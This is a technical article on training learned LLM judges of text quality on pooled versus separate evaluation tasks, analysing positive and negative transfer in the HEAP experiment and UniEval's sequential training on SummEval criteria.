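# Training One Judge of Text Quality on Many Evaluation Tasks: Mutual Benefit and Negative Transfer

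## How judges are trained, and what pooling their data can change

A learned judge is a language model trained to rate text. It either scores a single text, such as a summary, a translation or a chatbot's answer, or picks the better of two. Developers use judges in place of human raters to compare language models, filter training data, and check the steps of an automated agent. They also use judges to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that earn higher rewards.

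A general-purpose model prompted to rate text is called a prompted judge, and a small trained judge can still beat it where labels exist. In *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges*, Zangooei, Robati Shirzad and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, separately for six yes-or-no criteria such as correctness and safety. These judges averaged 87.9 out of 100 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure explained below, while the best of three prompted frontier models, Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged 78.6. The small judges had the advantage of training on examples from the same datasets as the test, so the gap shows how closely they match those datasets' labels rather than how well they judge text in general.

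Labels of this kind come in many small collections, each made for its own purpose. A developer can train a separate judge on each collection or one judge on all of them. Which option is more accurate depends on how much the collections have in common.

### What the labels look like

In pointwise judging, the judge scores one text alone, and a training example contains the text, any source it should match, and a rater's label, such as 4 out of 5. In pairwise judging, the judge chooses the better of two texts, and an example contains a prompt, two responses and the rater's choice. Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the labels. Some developers have the model imitate written answers that end in the right verdict. For pairwise judges, the dominant method is now reinforcement learning, according to *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective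 Self-Distillation* (2026). The model writes out its reasoning and a verdict, and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label.

One much-used collection is SummEval. Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, gathered ratings of 1,600 news summaries, which 16 systems had produced from 100 articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers, hired online, rated every summary from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

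- coherence: whether the sentences build into an organized whole
- consistency: whether the source article supports every statement
- fluency: whether the individual sentences are well formed
- relevance: whether the summary keeps the important content and leaves out the rest

A criterion is the quality a rater judges. An evaluation task is one criterion applied to one source dataset, so SummEval, which has four criteria, supplies four evaluation tasks.

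Other collections differ from it in almost every respect. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) compares datasets that include 1,000 machine-written questions, which in-house annotators rated for qualities such as answerability, and 10,754 translations with crowdsourced ratings. Raters of dialogue scored whether a chatbot asks a good amount of questions, which doesn't apply to translations. Scales also vary. Annotators for *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, choose response A, response B, a tie or "I am not sure" for each of relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. The judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) learned from the verdicts of a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of from human labels.

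Two groups of annotators can give unrelated labels even when they rate the same texts on the same criterion. Fabbri and colleagues found a correlation near zero between their experts' ratings and their crowdworkers' ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, scored all 1,600 summaries with one prompted judge and got an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts and 0.04 with the crowd. Carelessness among the crowdworkers is unlikely to explain this, since each one's ratings correlated at about 0.62 with the average of the other four. Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts had a second round in which they could see one another's scores, so the difference could come from who the raters were or from how they rated. A developer who pools two datasets because both have a column named "fluency" may therefore be combining two different tasks.

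### Criteria that rank the same texts differently

Two of the SummEval summaries describe one article, about a royal guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. One reads smoothly but states that the incident was "caught on a manhole cover". The other has its facts right but contains the words "caught on camera camera camera". Fabbri and colleagues report these average expert scores:

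| Summary | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Manhole" | 2.7 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.7 |
| "Camera" | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 4.3 |

On consistency the "camera" summary wins by three points, and on fluency it loses by three.

Such reversals are common enough to keep the correlations between criteria modest. Sai and colleagues took human ratings for six kinds of text and computed Kendall's tau for each pair of criteria. Tau is 1 when two sets of ratings put the texts in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Most pairs had values below 0.5. The highest value, 0.76, was between how interesting and how enjoyable a chatbot is. The correlations also depend partly on who does the rating. In SummEval, Narayanan calculated an average correlation between criteria of 0.438 for experts and 0.543 for crowdworkers, who distinguished less between the criteria. Labels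 for one criterion therefore carry some information about another, but they are a weak substitute for labels on that other criterion.

### Separate training, pooled training and transfer

In single-task training, a developer trains a judge on the data of one evaluation task only. The result is a specialist judge. In pooled training, also called multi-task or joint training, one judge learns from the combined data of several tasks. It minimizes a weighted sum of the tasks' losses, where a loss is a number that measures how far the judge's outputs are from the labels:

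L(θ) = Σ λ_e L_e(θ)

Here θ stands for the judge's parameters, L_e for the loss on task e, and λ_e for that task's weight. The weight is often the share of training examples that come from task e. A third method, weight merging, trains specialist judges separately and averages their parameters into one model.

Transfer is the change in a judge's accuracy on one task that comes from also training it on other tasks. It is positive if the pooled judge is more accurate on that task than the task's specialist, and negative if it is less accurate. A pooled judge can gain accuracy on one task and lose it on another in the same training run, and an average over tasks doesn't show this.

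Researchers test judges on held-out items and on held-out tasks. Held-out items are new examples from a task the judge trained on, such as fluency ratings of summaries it has not seen. Accuracy on these items shows whether pooling improves known tasks. A held-out task is one that contributed no data to the training pool. Accuracy on it shows whether the judge can apply a new criterion, or handle a new kind of text, without labels for it. No specialist exists for a held-out task, so the natural comparison is with the model before training.

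### Measures of accuracy

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the same text as the raters. With two options and no ties, guessing gives 50%, so a judge at 60% is only a fifth of the way from chance to perfect accuracy.

Spearman correlation converts the judge's scores and the human scores to ranks, then correlates the ranks. It is 1 when the two orders are the same, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Because it depends only on the order of the scores, a judge that always scores one point too low has a Spearman correlation of 1 even though all its scores are wrong.

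Macro-F1 suits labels that fall into classes, such as safe and unsafe. For each class, precision is the share of items the judge gives that label that truly belong to the class, recall is the share of the class's true members that the judge labels correctly, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 values, with every class counted equally, which matters when some classes are much more common than others. Suppose raters give 90% of summaries a 5 for fluency and spread the rest over the other four scores. A judge that always answers 5 agrees with them 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 over the five scores is only about 0.19, and its Spearman correlation is undefined because its scores never vary.

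### Reasons to expect gains and losses

Pooling can help because some evaluation tasks require the same skills. Checking a summary against an article and checking an answer against a document both require the judge to find unsupported statements, so labels for either task could teach that skill. Pooling also reduces overfitting by supplying more data. A large model can memorize a thousand labels along with the quirks of the texts, but examples from other tasks make this harder.

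But tasks also compete for a model's limited capacity, and large datasets can outweigh small ones. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, trained translation models on about 41 million English–French examples and 0.6 million English–Romanian ones. Simply combining the two datasets would make Romanian about 1.5% of the training data. The best results across both languages came from sampling about 30% Romanian and 70% French, which also beat equal shares. A bad result from pooling may therefore be due to the mixing proportions rather than the tasks themselves. Putting every task in a text-in, text-out format does not remove the problem. Mueller, Andrews and Dredze (2022), in *Do Text-to-Text Multi-Task Learners Suffer from Task Conflict?*, found about the same gains and losses in such models as in models with a separate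 output layer for each task.

### Whether the judge is told the criterion

The two guard summaries are a problem for a judge that gives a single unlabelled score. If its training data mix consistency and fluency ratings without marking which is which, the "camera" summary appears once with a 5.0 and once with a 1.7. The score that minimizes the squared error is the average, 3.35. The "manhole" summary, with a 2.0 and a 4.7, has the same average, so the judge learns that the two are equally good, which is wrong on both criteria. Pairwise labels have the same problem, because "camera" wins on one criterion and loses on the other.

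The two labels do not contradict each other when the judge is told the criterion. The word "consistency" or "fluency" is then part of the input, so each label belongs to a different input, and a single model can fit both.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a judge learns from pairwise labels when it isn't told which criterion each label reflects. They call the missing criterion "hidden context", and their example is a dataset that combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. The standard training method assumes that raters prefer text a to text b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), where u is the judge's score. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, this method learns scores that rank texts by Borda count, which is a text's average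 probability of being preferred to the other texts.

A judge trained on pooled comparisons can score one text above another even when most raters who compared the two preferred the second. Suppose raters use fluency in 60% of comparisons, ranking three texts A, B, C, and consistency in the other 40%, ranking them B, C, A. Text A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% of those with C, an average of 60%. Text B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, an average of 70%, so the judge will score B above A.

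Task labels can matter a great deal in pooled training. When Mueller and colleagues removed the short task labels from their pooled model's inputs, its accuracy at deciding whether one sentence follows from another fell from 68.47% to 50.99%, close to guessing. But naming the criterion does not guarantee that the judge applies it. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, found that GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria correlated with each other more strongly than human scores did. In *Omni-Reward* (2025), GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped by 26.32% on cases where the stated criterion required the opposite of the preference the model showed without one. Both are old prompted models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to current models or to trained judges. A label such as "overall quality" also leaves part of the criterion unspecified,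 because raters may weigh safety against usefulness differently. *JudgeProfile* (2026) recommends that judge training specify which attributes take priority and how to resolve trade-offs between them.

### What one pooled training step does

A told judge escapes the contradiction in the labels, but its tasks still share parameters, and a change that helps one can harm another. The effect of a single step has a simple approximation. The gradient g_e is the direction in parameter space in which the loss on task e rises fastest. Training moves the parameters a small distance against the gradient, and the step size η sets how far. In pooled training the step follows the weighted sum of all the tasks' gradients. Shi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Recon*, give the first-order effect of one task's step on another task's loss as −η times the inner product of the two gradients. Adding up the weighted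 contributions of all tasks gives

change in L_e ≈ −η [ λ_e‖g_e‖² + Σ λ_d⟨g_e, g_d⟩ ]

where the sum runs over every other task d. The first term is the progress that task e makes from its own data. The inner product ⟨g_e, g_d⟩ is positive when the two tasks pull the parameters in similar directions and negative when they pull in opposing ones.

Take two tasks with equal weights of 0.5, a step size of 0.1 and ‖g_e‖² = 1. Trained alone, with a weight of 1, task e would lower its loss by 0.10 in one step. The pooled step gives:

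| Inner product with the other task | Change in the loss on task e |
|---|---|
| +0.6 | −0.08 |
| 0 | −0.05 |
| −0.6 | −0.02 |
| −1.4 | +0.02 |

When the inner product is −0.6, the other task slows learning on task e to a fifth of its speed alone. Below −1, it reverses learning. An inner product of −1.4 requires the other task's gradient to be at least 1.4 times as long as g_e, so in this example a pooled step harms task e only if the other gradient is longer than g_e as well as opposed to it. Even at +0.6, the pooled step helps task e less than a step on its own data would, because half the weight goes to the other task. The benefit of pooling has to come from the whole course of training and from better performance on new texts, which the formula doesn't cover.

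For the same reason, a negative inner product is weak evidence of negative transfer. In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, and they say that such conflict is not harmful by itself. They expect harm when the gradients also differ greatly in length and the loss surface curves sharply, which makes the first-order estimate unreliable. In experiments by Mueller and colleagues, measured conflict rarely predicted which models would suffer negative transfer. *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning* (2026) warns, based on work with molecules, that if two tasks share no samples, the similarity of their gradients may reflect differences between the samples. Judge datasets usually contain different texts, so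 the warning plausibly applies to them.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

Theory does not settle whether pooling helps, so only experiments can answer the question. But comparisons of pooled and single-task training can be misleading in several ways.

The specialist and the pooled judge should start from the same base model and have the same labels for the target task. Otherwise, a gain may come from extra target labels rather than from the other tasks.

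Compute is harder to equalize. If ten tasks have 1,000 labels each and training makes three passes over the data, the specialist processes 3,000 examples and the pooled judge processes 30,000. Giving the specialist ten times as many passes risks overfitting, but if the pooled judge stops at 3,000 examples, it uses less than a third of the target labels. Careful researchers report which option they chose, or train each judge until its accuracy on separate validation data stops improving.

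The pooled judge and the single-task specialists also need equal tuning. Xin and colleagues found that results varied six to seven times as much across only three widely spaced learning rates as across random seeds, so repeated runs at one setting can make an accidental gain look reliable. Poorly tuned specialists make pooling look better than it is. *Multi-task problems are not multi-objective* (2021) reports single-task scores of 0.93 and 0.91 on a pair of image tasks where an earlier study had reported 0.91 and 0.88, and treats any pooled model that beats single-task ones as suspect. That is too strict for judges with few labels, where extra data is a reason to expect a gain, but such a result is still a good reason to check the specialist's tuning first.

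Test texts must stay out of training, and pooling makes this harder. SummEval has 16 summaries of each article. Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, split the summaries without grouping them by article, which can put summaries of the same article in both the training and test sets, as they acknowledge. Pooling also means that a summary in the fluency test set may be in the consistency training set. Because ratings on different criteria correlate, its consistency label gives the pooled judge some information about its fluency rating, which a judge trained only on fluency doesn't get. To prevent this, researchers have to assign whole articles to training or to testing, and make the same assignment for every task in the pool.

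## Twenty-two evaluation tasks from eight datasets: the HEAP experiment

Mehri and Shwartz (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Generative Models with Instruction Tuning*, made an early and unusually direct comparison of pooled and single-task training. They trained a specialist judge for each of 22 evaluation tasks and one pooled judge on all of them, starting every judge from the same small language model. The pooled judge was on average 5.58 percentage points more accurate than the specialists, but the change on individual tasks ranged from a gain of almost 29 points to a loss of almost 7.

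### Where the pairs come from

The data form a collection called HEAP, short for Human Evaluations of Answer Pairs. Its 22 tasks come from eight datasets:

- **Why-questions (three tasks).** Lal, Mooney and colleagues (2021), in *TellMeWhy*, collected questions about short stories, such as why a character called Cam ordered a pizza. Raters scored answers from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and for validity, meaning whether the answer makes sense with the story. The third task is whether the question is comprehensible and the story contains its answer.
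- **Counter-narratives (five tasks).** A counter-narrative is a reply that argues against a hateful post. Tekiroğlu, Bonaldi and colleagues (2022), in *Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech*, had two trained annotators judge 200 posts with five machine-written replies each. The annotators rated suitability, specificity and grammaticality, marked the replies they would be willing to use, and picked the best of the five.
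- **CHASM (four tasks).** Ashida and Komachi (2022), in *Towards Automatic Generation of Messages Countering Online Hate Speech and Microaggressions*, asked crowdworkers how offensive and how informative such replies are and whether they oppose the post. The workers also rated the offensiveness of the post itself.
- **Story rewriting (five tasks).** In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation* (2019), a model rewrites a story's ending after one sentence of the story has changed. Crowdworkers compared endings on questions such as whether they keep to the original plot.
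- **Inference (two tasks).** Raters judged how much a new fact strengthens or weakens a conclusion.
- **Advice, commonsense sentences and HellaSwag (one task each).** The first two concern the helpfulness of advice and the plausibility of sentences built from given words. *HellaSwag* (2019) is a test in which a model must find the real continuation of a text among false ones.

The datasets use different rating scales, so Mehri and Shwartz converted the data into 229,104 pairs in which one text had done better than the other. The conversion discards the size of the difference, since a 5 against a 1 and a 5 against a 4 give the same kind of pair. It may also have introduced errors. On CHASM's offensiveness scale, 1 means "not offensive" and 4 means "completely offensive", but 0 means "not sure". If the conversion used the raw numbers, it treated replies rated "not sure" as less offensive than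 replies rated "not offensive".

Pairing also makes some tasks look larger than they are. HEAP's 29,970 pairs for the offensiveness of posts come from only a few hundred posts, because each post can form a pair with every other.

HellaSwag supplies 149,841 pairs, 65% of the total, and none of them have graded human ratings. A program wrote the false endings. The dataset's creators trained classifiers to tell these from real endings, replaced the ones that were easy to spot, and repeated the process. People only checked the result, removing false endings that seemed realistic. Most of the pool therefore trains a judge to separate real text from convincing fakes, which is a different skill from rating the quality of a reply.

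### The judge and the four ways of training it

The base model is BART-base, which has 140 million parameters, less than a fiftieth as many as the Qwen3-8B judges described earlier. It takes an instruction, the context and the text to be judged as input. A final layer turns the model's internal representation of this input into a single score, r.

The instruction states the criterion the judge should apply. For advice, it reads "Determine how helpful the advice is given a situation and advice." Mehri and Shwartz wrote several instructions for each task and kept the one with the best accuracy on validation data.

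For each pair, training lowers the loss

L = log(1 + exp(r_bad − r_good))

where r_good is the score of the text that raters preferred and r_bad the score of the other. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the better text leads by 2 the loss is 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the loss is 2.13. The pressure to change the scores also depends on the gap. It is about seven times as strong when the better text trails by 2 as when it leads by 2, so training concentrates on pairs that the judge has in the wrong order. This is the loss for the standard preference model described earlier. The judge learns from comparisons, but once trained it scores one text at a time.

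Besides the untrained model, the specialists and the pooled judge, Mehri and Shwartz tested two kinds of judge on held-out tasks:

- **Cross-task:** the judge learns from the other 21 tasks.
- **Cross-cluster:** the judge learns only from a hand-picked group of similar tasks.

They randomly split each task's pairs into 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The main measure is pairwise accuracy, averaged over runs with different random seeds.

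### The average gain and what it is made of

The untrained model performed at chance. Mehri and Shwartz give its average accuracy as 50.58%, although the 22 figures they list for it average 48.28%. The specialists averaged 63.24%, the pooled judge 68.82%, and the cross-task judges 54.85%. The rows below are ordered from the least accurate specialist to the most accurate.

| Evaluation task | Pairs | Specialist | Pooled | Change | Task held out |
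|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why-questions: validity of answer | 598 | 44.35 | 65.22 | +20.87 | 58.87 |
| Story rewriting: fit with premise | 4,400 | 49.60 | 56.00 | +6.40 | 44.67 |
| Story rewriting: sequence of events | 4,400 | 49.64 | 58.93 | +9.29 | 56.55 |
| Counter-narratives: best reply | 1,000 | 50.60 | 79.32 | +28.72 | 63.00 |
| Story rewriting: fit with premise and changed sentence | 4,400 | 51.80 | 57.38 | +5.58 | 48.09 |
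| Counter-narratives: specificity | 1,139 | 54.39 | 64.03 | +9.64 | 48.54 |
| Story rewriting: fit with changed sentence | 4,400 | 55.33 | 61.67 | +6.34 | 55.00 |
| Counter-narratives: suitability | 1,471 | 58.64 | 68.03 | +9.39 | 64.64 |
| Why-questions: answerability of question | 1,917 | 58.96 | 75.17 | +16.21 | 42.19 |
| Inference: strengthening | 7,176 | 60.82 | 59.26 | −1.56 | 61.84 |
| Counter-narratives: willingness to use | 884 | 64.54 | 68.18 | +3.64 | 68.16 |
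| Inference: weakening | 7,176 | 65.43 | 69.68 | +4.25 | 62.03 |
| Advice: helpfulness | 1,200 | 67.33 | 66.94 | −0.39 | 55.84 |
| CHASM: offensiveness of reply | 685 | 67.35 | 69.12 | +1.77 | 28.50 |
| HellaSwag: real continuation | 149,841 | 67.91 | 65.62 | −2.29 | 51.19 |
| CHASM: offensiveness of post | 29,970 | 68.81 | 66.43 | −2.38 | 49.55 |
| Why-questions: grammaticality | 598 | 69.47 | 78.07 | +8.60 | 58.12 |
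| Story rewriting: plot | 4,400 | 70.72 | 75.36 | +4.64 | 50.24 |
| CHASM: stance of reply | 724 | 76.39 | 71.30 | −5.09 | 51.60 |
| Counter-narratives: grammaticality | 863 | 77.67 | 82.17 | +4.50 | 62.84 |
| Commonsense sentences: plausibility | 1,079 | 77.96 | 79.32 | +1.36 | 54.32 |
| CHASM: informativeness of reply | 783 | 83.59 | 76.92 | −6.67 | 70.88 |

Sixteen tasks gained and six lost. If pooling made no difference and each task were an independent coin flip, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time. The tasks are not independent, though, because many share texts.

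Three tasks account for 54% of the total gain: identifying the best counter-narrative, judging whether an answer is valid, and judging whether a question is answerable. The other nineteen gained 3.0 points on average.

The largest of these gains may be due to a misprint. The pooled accuracy listed for the best counter-narrative is 79.32%, the same figure listed for commonsense sentences. That figure fits a commonsense test set of 108 pairs. The counter-narrative task should have 100 test pairs, which fits its other results, but no average of three or five runs on 100 pairs comes to 79.32%. Pooling probably helped on this task, since even a judge trained without its labels reached 63.00%, against the specialist's 50.60%, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The average gain over the other 21 tasks is 4.5 points.

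The HellaSwag result, by contrast, is precise. A tenth of its pairs is about 15,000, so the sampling error is about 0.4 points, and accuracy hardly varied between runs. The pooled judge was 2.29 points worse than the specialist on this task. It had made 16 passes over the HellaSwag data and the specialist 17, so too little training on the task doesn't explain the gap. A plausible cause is that the tasks competed for the capacity of a 140-million-parameter model, although other training settings differed too.

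### Weak specialists gained more than small datasets

Task size was only weakly related to the gain from training on several tasks. The correlation between a task's number of examples and its gain was −0.25. HellaSwag is so much larger than the rest that it could distort this figure, but using the logarithm of the number of examples gives −0.29. These results offer little support for the idea that smaller tasks gain more, which is a simple version of Mehri and Shwartz's suggestion that such training can help future tasks with few or no human labels.

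Scores rose on some of the smallest tasks and fell on others. Grammaticality and validity of answers, with 598 pairs each, gained 8.60 and 20.87 points. The stance and informativeness of replies in CHASM, with 724 and 783 pairs, lost 5.09 and 6.67 points. The average gain was 6.4 points across the twelve tasks with fewer than 1,500 pairs and 4.6 points across the ten larger ones. Without the doubtful counter-narrative result, the average for the smaller tasks falls to 4.3.

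The specialist's own accuracy predicts the gain better, with a correlation of −0.70 (−0.71 without the doubtful result). All nine tasks with a specialist below 60% improved. The other thirteen improved by only 0.8 points on average, and six of them got worse. Mehri and Shwartz interpret this as a difference between easy and difficult criteria, since a model can learn an easy one, such as grammar, from the task's own labels and gains little from other tasks.

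Part of this pattern is a statistical artifact. The gain is the pooled accuracy minus the specialist's accuracy, so a specialist that scores low by bad luck inflates the gain. Correlating the gain with the average of the two accuracies, a common way to reduce this problem, weakens the correlation to −0.40. A real tendency probably remains, but it is weaker than the first figure suggests.

Low accuracy can also come from poor training. The specialist for the validity of answers scored 44.35%, worse than guessing, so more than 5 of the 20.87 points that pooling gained on this task only raise accuracy to chance level. For the answerability of questions, the specialist's accuracy had a spread of 14.58 points across runs, compared with 2.10 for the pooled judge. The specialist probably failed to learn the task in some of those runs. Across all tasks, the reported spread averages 5.4 points for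 specialists and 2.9 for the pooled judge, so pooling also made training more reliable in this experiment.

The learning rates give another reason to apply the earlier warning about weak specialists: better tuning of single-task training might have removed some of the average gain. Mehri and Shwartz chose each specialist's learning rate from three options by its validation accuracy. The seven specialists given the highest rate, 0.0003, averaged 55.6% on the test data, while the other fifteen averaged 66.8%. Pooling raised accuracy by 10.6 points on those seven tasks and by 3.3 on the rest. The high rate may have destabilized training, or the tasks may simply have been hard, which would make the choice of rate nearly arbitrary. The choice was noisy in any case, because the smallest tasks had only about 60 validation pairs.

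The judges also had very different amounts of training. The judge trained on the pool went through about 2.9 million pairs in sixteen passes, while the validity specialist went through fewer than 5,000 in ten passes over its own data. Still, Mehri and Shwartz tried up to 20 passes for the specialists and used validation data to choose the number, so a few more passes would probably not have closed the gap.

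### How much the small test sets can show

A tenth of 598 pairs is about 60, and an accuracy near 50% measured on 60 pairs has a sampling error of about 6.5 points. Retraining with new seeds doesn't reduce this error, because every run is tested on the same pairs.

Some test sets were apparently even smaller. The percentages published for grammaticality of answers and for validity can't come from three or five runs on 60 pairs. They fit test sets of 38 or 39 pairs for grammaticality and 46 or 47 for validity. The results for the five story-rewriting tasks fit sets of 50 to 69 pairs, although a tenth of the listed data would be 440. Ties are a possible reason, because a tied pair has no better text to learn from. In *Counterfactual Story Reasoning and Generation*, workers who compared endings from two similar models for fit with the premise called them equally good 71% of the time.

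All five story tasks gained from pooling, by 4.6 to 9.3 points, but no single gain can be distinguished from sampling error. Accuracy after pooling was still between 56% and 62% on four of the five. The judge has to rank nearly identical endings differently depending on the question. In one comparison between two models, workers preferred the first model's endings on plot by 57.5% to 13.5%, but the second model's on respecting the changed sentence by 29.5% to 20.0%. The instruction specifies the question, but a small judge model has to reach opposite verdicts from small differences in wording.

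### Accuracy and rank correlation

For eleven tasks, Mehri and Shwartz also calculated the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and the original human ratings. The average rose from 0.33 for the specialists to 0.38 for the pooled judge. Two tasks account for nearly all of the rise, because the gains and losses on the other nine almost cancel. The correlation rose from −0.026 to 0.293 for validity of answers and from 0.143 to 0.413 for suitability of counter-narratives.

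On two tasks, the pooled judge did better than the specialist on one measure and worse on the other. For grammaticality of answers, its accuracy was 8.60 points higher, but its correlation was lower, at 0.231 against the specialist's 0.379. For the stance of replies, its accuracy was 5.09 points lower, but its correlation was slightly higher, at 0.461 against 0.436.

Such disagreement is possible because a pair counts as right or wrong regardless of how far apart its two texts rank, whereas one badly misplaced text can lower a rank correlation considerably. Grammaticality ratings may also cluster near the top of the scale. When Lal and colleagues had people rate human-written answers, the raters judged 99% of them grammatical. If machine-written answers do nearly as well, most of the ranking depends on small differences among good answers. With so few test texts, though, chance alone could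 explain both disagreements. It is safest to conclude that the experiment doesn't establish whether pooling helped the judge of grammaticality.

The losses on informativeness are better supported, because accuracy fell from 83.59% to 76.92% and correlation also fell, from 0.574 to 0.472. The informativeness specialist was the most accurate of the 22. It had only about 630 training pairs, but adding the other tasks' data still did not help.

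### Judging a criterion without its labels

When the target task was held out, average accuracy was only about 5 points above chance. Describing the criterion to a small model was a poor substitute for training it on labels for the task. The cross-task judge still beat the specialist on six tasks, but four of those six specialists had accuracy below 60%.

The cross-task judge scored far below chance on one task, the offensiveness of replies, with an accuracy of 28.50%. Mehri and Shwartz found no explanation, but the direction of the labels could be one. The instruction asks how offensive the reply is, so the more offensive reply may be the "good" one in each pair. A judge that has learned from other tasks to give better replies higher scores would then order these pairs backward. With the task's own labels in the pool, accuracy was 69.12%, slightly above the specialist's, so if the direction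 was reversed, the pooled judge learned the exception.

Mehri and Shwartz then tested whether a smaller pool of related tasks works better than everything else combined. The target's own labels were again absent:

| Group of tasks | Trained on all other tasks | Trained on the group only |
|---|---|---|
| Need understanding of the context (9 tasks) | 55.26 | 50.03 |
| Need little or no understanding of the context (10 tasks) | 52.96 | 55.67 |
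| Concern hate speech (9 tasks) | 56.41 | 60.30 |

The first group combined advice, commonsense, stories and inference, and training on it left the judges' accuracy at chance. HellaSwag makes up 86% of this group's data, but removing it in a preliminary test lowered average accuracy by another point, so its dominance doesn't explain the failure. The tasks all require understanding the context, but that similarity was apparently too general to support transfer.

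The hate-speech group did better with about a sixth of the full pool's data, but two tasks account for nearly all of its gain. Accuracy on the stance of replies rose from 51.60% to 67.58%, and accuracy on their offensiveness rose from 28.50% to 45.38%, which is still below chance. The other seven tasks gained 0.3 points on average, and accuracy on informativeness fell from 70.88% to 57.00%. The same two tasks also account for the second group's entire gain.

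Mehri and Shwartz also report gains for groups drawn from a single dataset: from 48.66% to 53.06% for why-questions, from 60.56% to 61.94% for inference and from 50.91% to 53.22% for story rewriting. The first two appear to be losses with the before and after figures swapped. Averaging their task-by-task results for judges trained on all other tasks gives 53.06% for why-questions and 61.94% for inference, so these must be the figures before the pool was narrowed. Only story rewriting improved, and it stayed close to chance. Narrowing the pool helped in three of the experiment's groups and hurt in three, which is weak support for choosing tasks by apparent similarity.

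### Texts that appear under several criteria

The random split may also have put test texts for one criterion in the training data for another, a risk described earlier. Tekiroğlu and colleagues had the same 1,000 replies rated on all five of their criteria. Lal and colleagues had each answer rated for both grammaticality and validity, and Ashida and Komachi's released data include scores for every reply on offensiveness, stance and informativeness. Mehri and Shwartz describe splitting each task's pairs at random and mention no step that keeps a text on the same side of the split in every task. If there was no such step, a test reply that appears in one pair under a second criterion had an 80% chance of being in the pooled judge's training data for that criterion. A reply in several such pairs was almost certain to be in it.

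Such exposure helps most where criteria agree, as several of these do. The five language models that wrote the counter-narratives rank in the same order on average suitability, how often annotators would use their replies, and how often their reply was the best. The cross-task judges also had this advantage, and two of their highest accuracies are on these replies, at 68.16% for willingness to use and 64.64% for suitability.

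This leakage is inferred from how the data were built, and its effect is unknown. The specialists' training data could also include test texts, in other pairs from the same task. Shared texts also did not prevent the losses on stance and informativeness.

Three tasks (advice, HellaSwag and commonsense sentences) cannot have benefited in this way, because each is the only one from its dataset. Their average change was −0.4 points, compared with +6.5 for the other nineteen. Leakage would produce this difference, but so would real transfer between criteria that concern the same kind of text. These three tasks also had specialists above 67%, and the ten other tasks with a specialist above 60% gained only 1.2 points on average, so most of the difference may come from how accurate the specialists already were.

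## Four criteria in one model: UniEval and the order of training

Pooling training data raised average accuracy in the HEAP experiment. But a year earlier, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) had reported in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* that their judge, UniEval, when trained on pooled data, agreed less with human raters on all four SummEval criteria than separate judges trained on one criterion each did. Training UniEval on one criterion after another, while repeating some of the earlier data, recovered most of the loss.

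### A yes-or-no question for each criterion

UniEval's input includes a question that states the criterion. For coherence, it consists of the summary, the article and "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The base model is T5-large, a language model that takes text as input and produces text as output. The score comes from the probabilities of two possible answers:

s = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

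If "Yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "No" has a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. For fluency and consistency, the judge scores each sentence separately, and the summary's score is the average.

The training data contain no human ratings. Zhong and colleagues built 30,000 examples for each criterion, half of them good and half bad. The good ones are reference summaries from a news dataset. A program makes the bad ones by damaging good ones:

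| Criterion | How a good summary becomes a bad one |
|---|---|
| Coherence | Replace one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary |
| Consistency | Swap in an antonym, change a number or a name, or cut part of a sentence |
| Fluency | Repeat, delete or shuffle a short run of words |
| Relevance | Replace several sentences with sentences from similar summaries |

The fluency rule produces faults much like "caught on camera camera camera" in the SummEval example. It also labels some fluent sentences as bad. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that deleting an unimportant phrase can leave a sentence perfectly fluent.

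The test uses expert ratings, so a judge's result depends both on how well it learned to detect these artificial faults and on how closely they resemble what raters dislike.

### Separate, pooled and sequential training

Zhong and colleagues compared specialists and a pooled judge with a sequential judge, which learned coherence first, then fluency, consistency and relevance. At each new stage they added a random 20% of the data for the earlier criteria. This technique, called replay, guards against forgetting, in which training on a new task lowers accuracy on old ones. The Spearman correlations with SummEval's expert ratings were:

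| Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | 0.546 | 0.472 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.479 |
| Pooled | 0.495 | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.424 | 0.443 |
| Sequential with replay | 0.575 | 0.446 | 0.449 | 0.426 | 0.474 |

The sequential judge nearly matched the specialists on average. It beat them on coherence and fluency but fell short on consistency and relevance. It was hardly better than the pooled judge on relevance. Coherence alone accounts for about two thirds of its improvement over the pooled judge.

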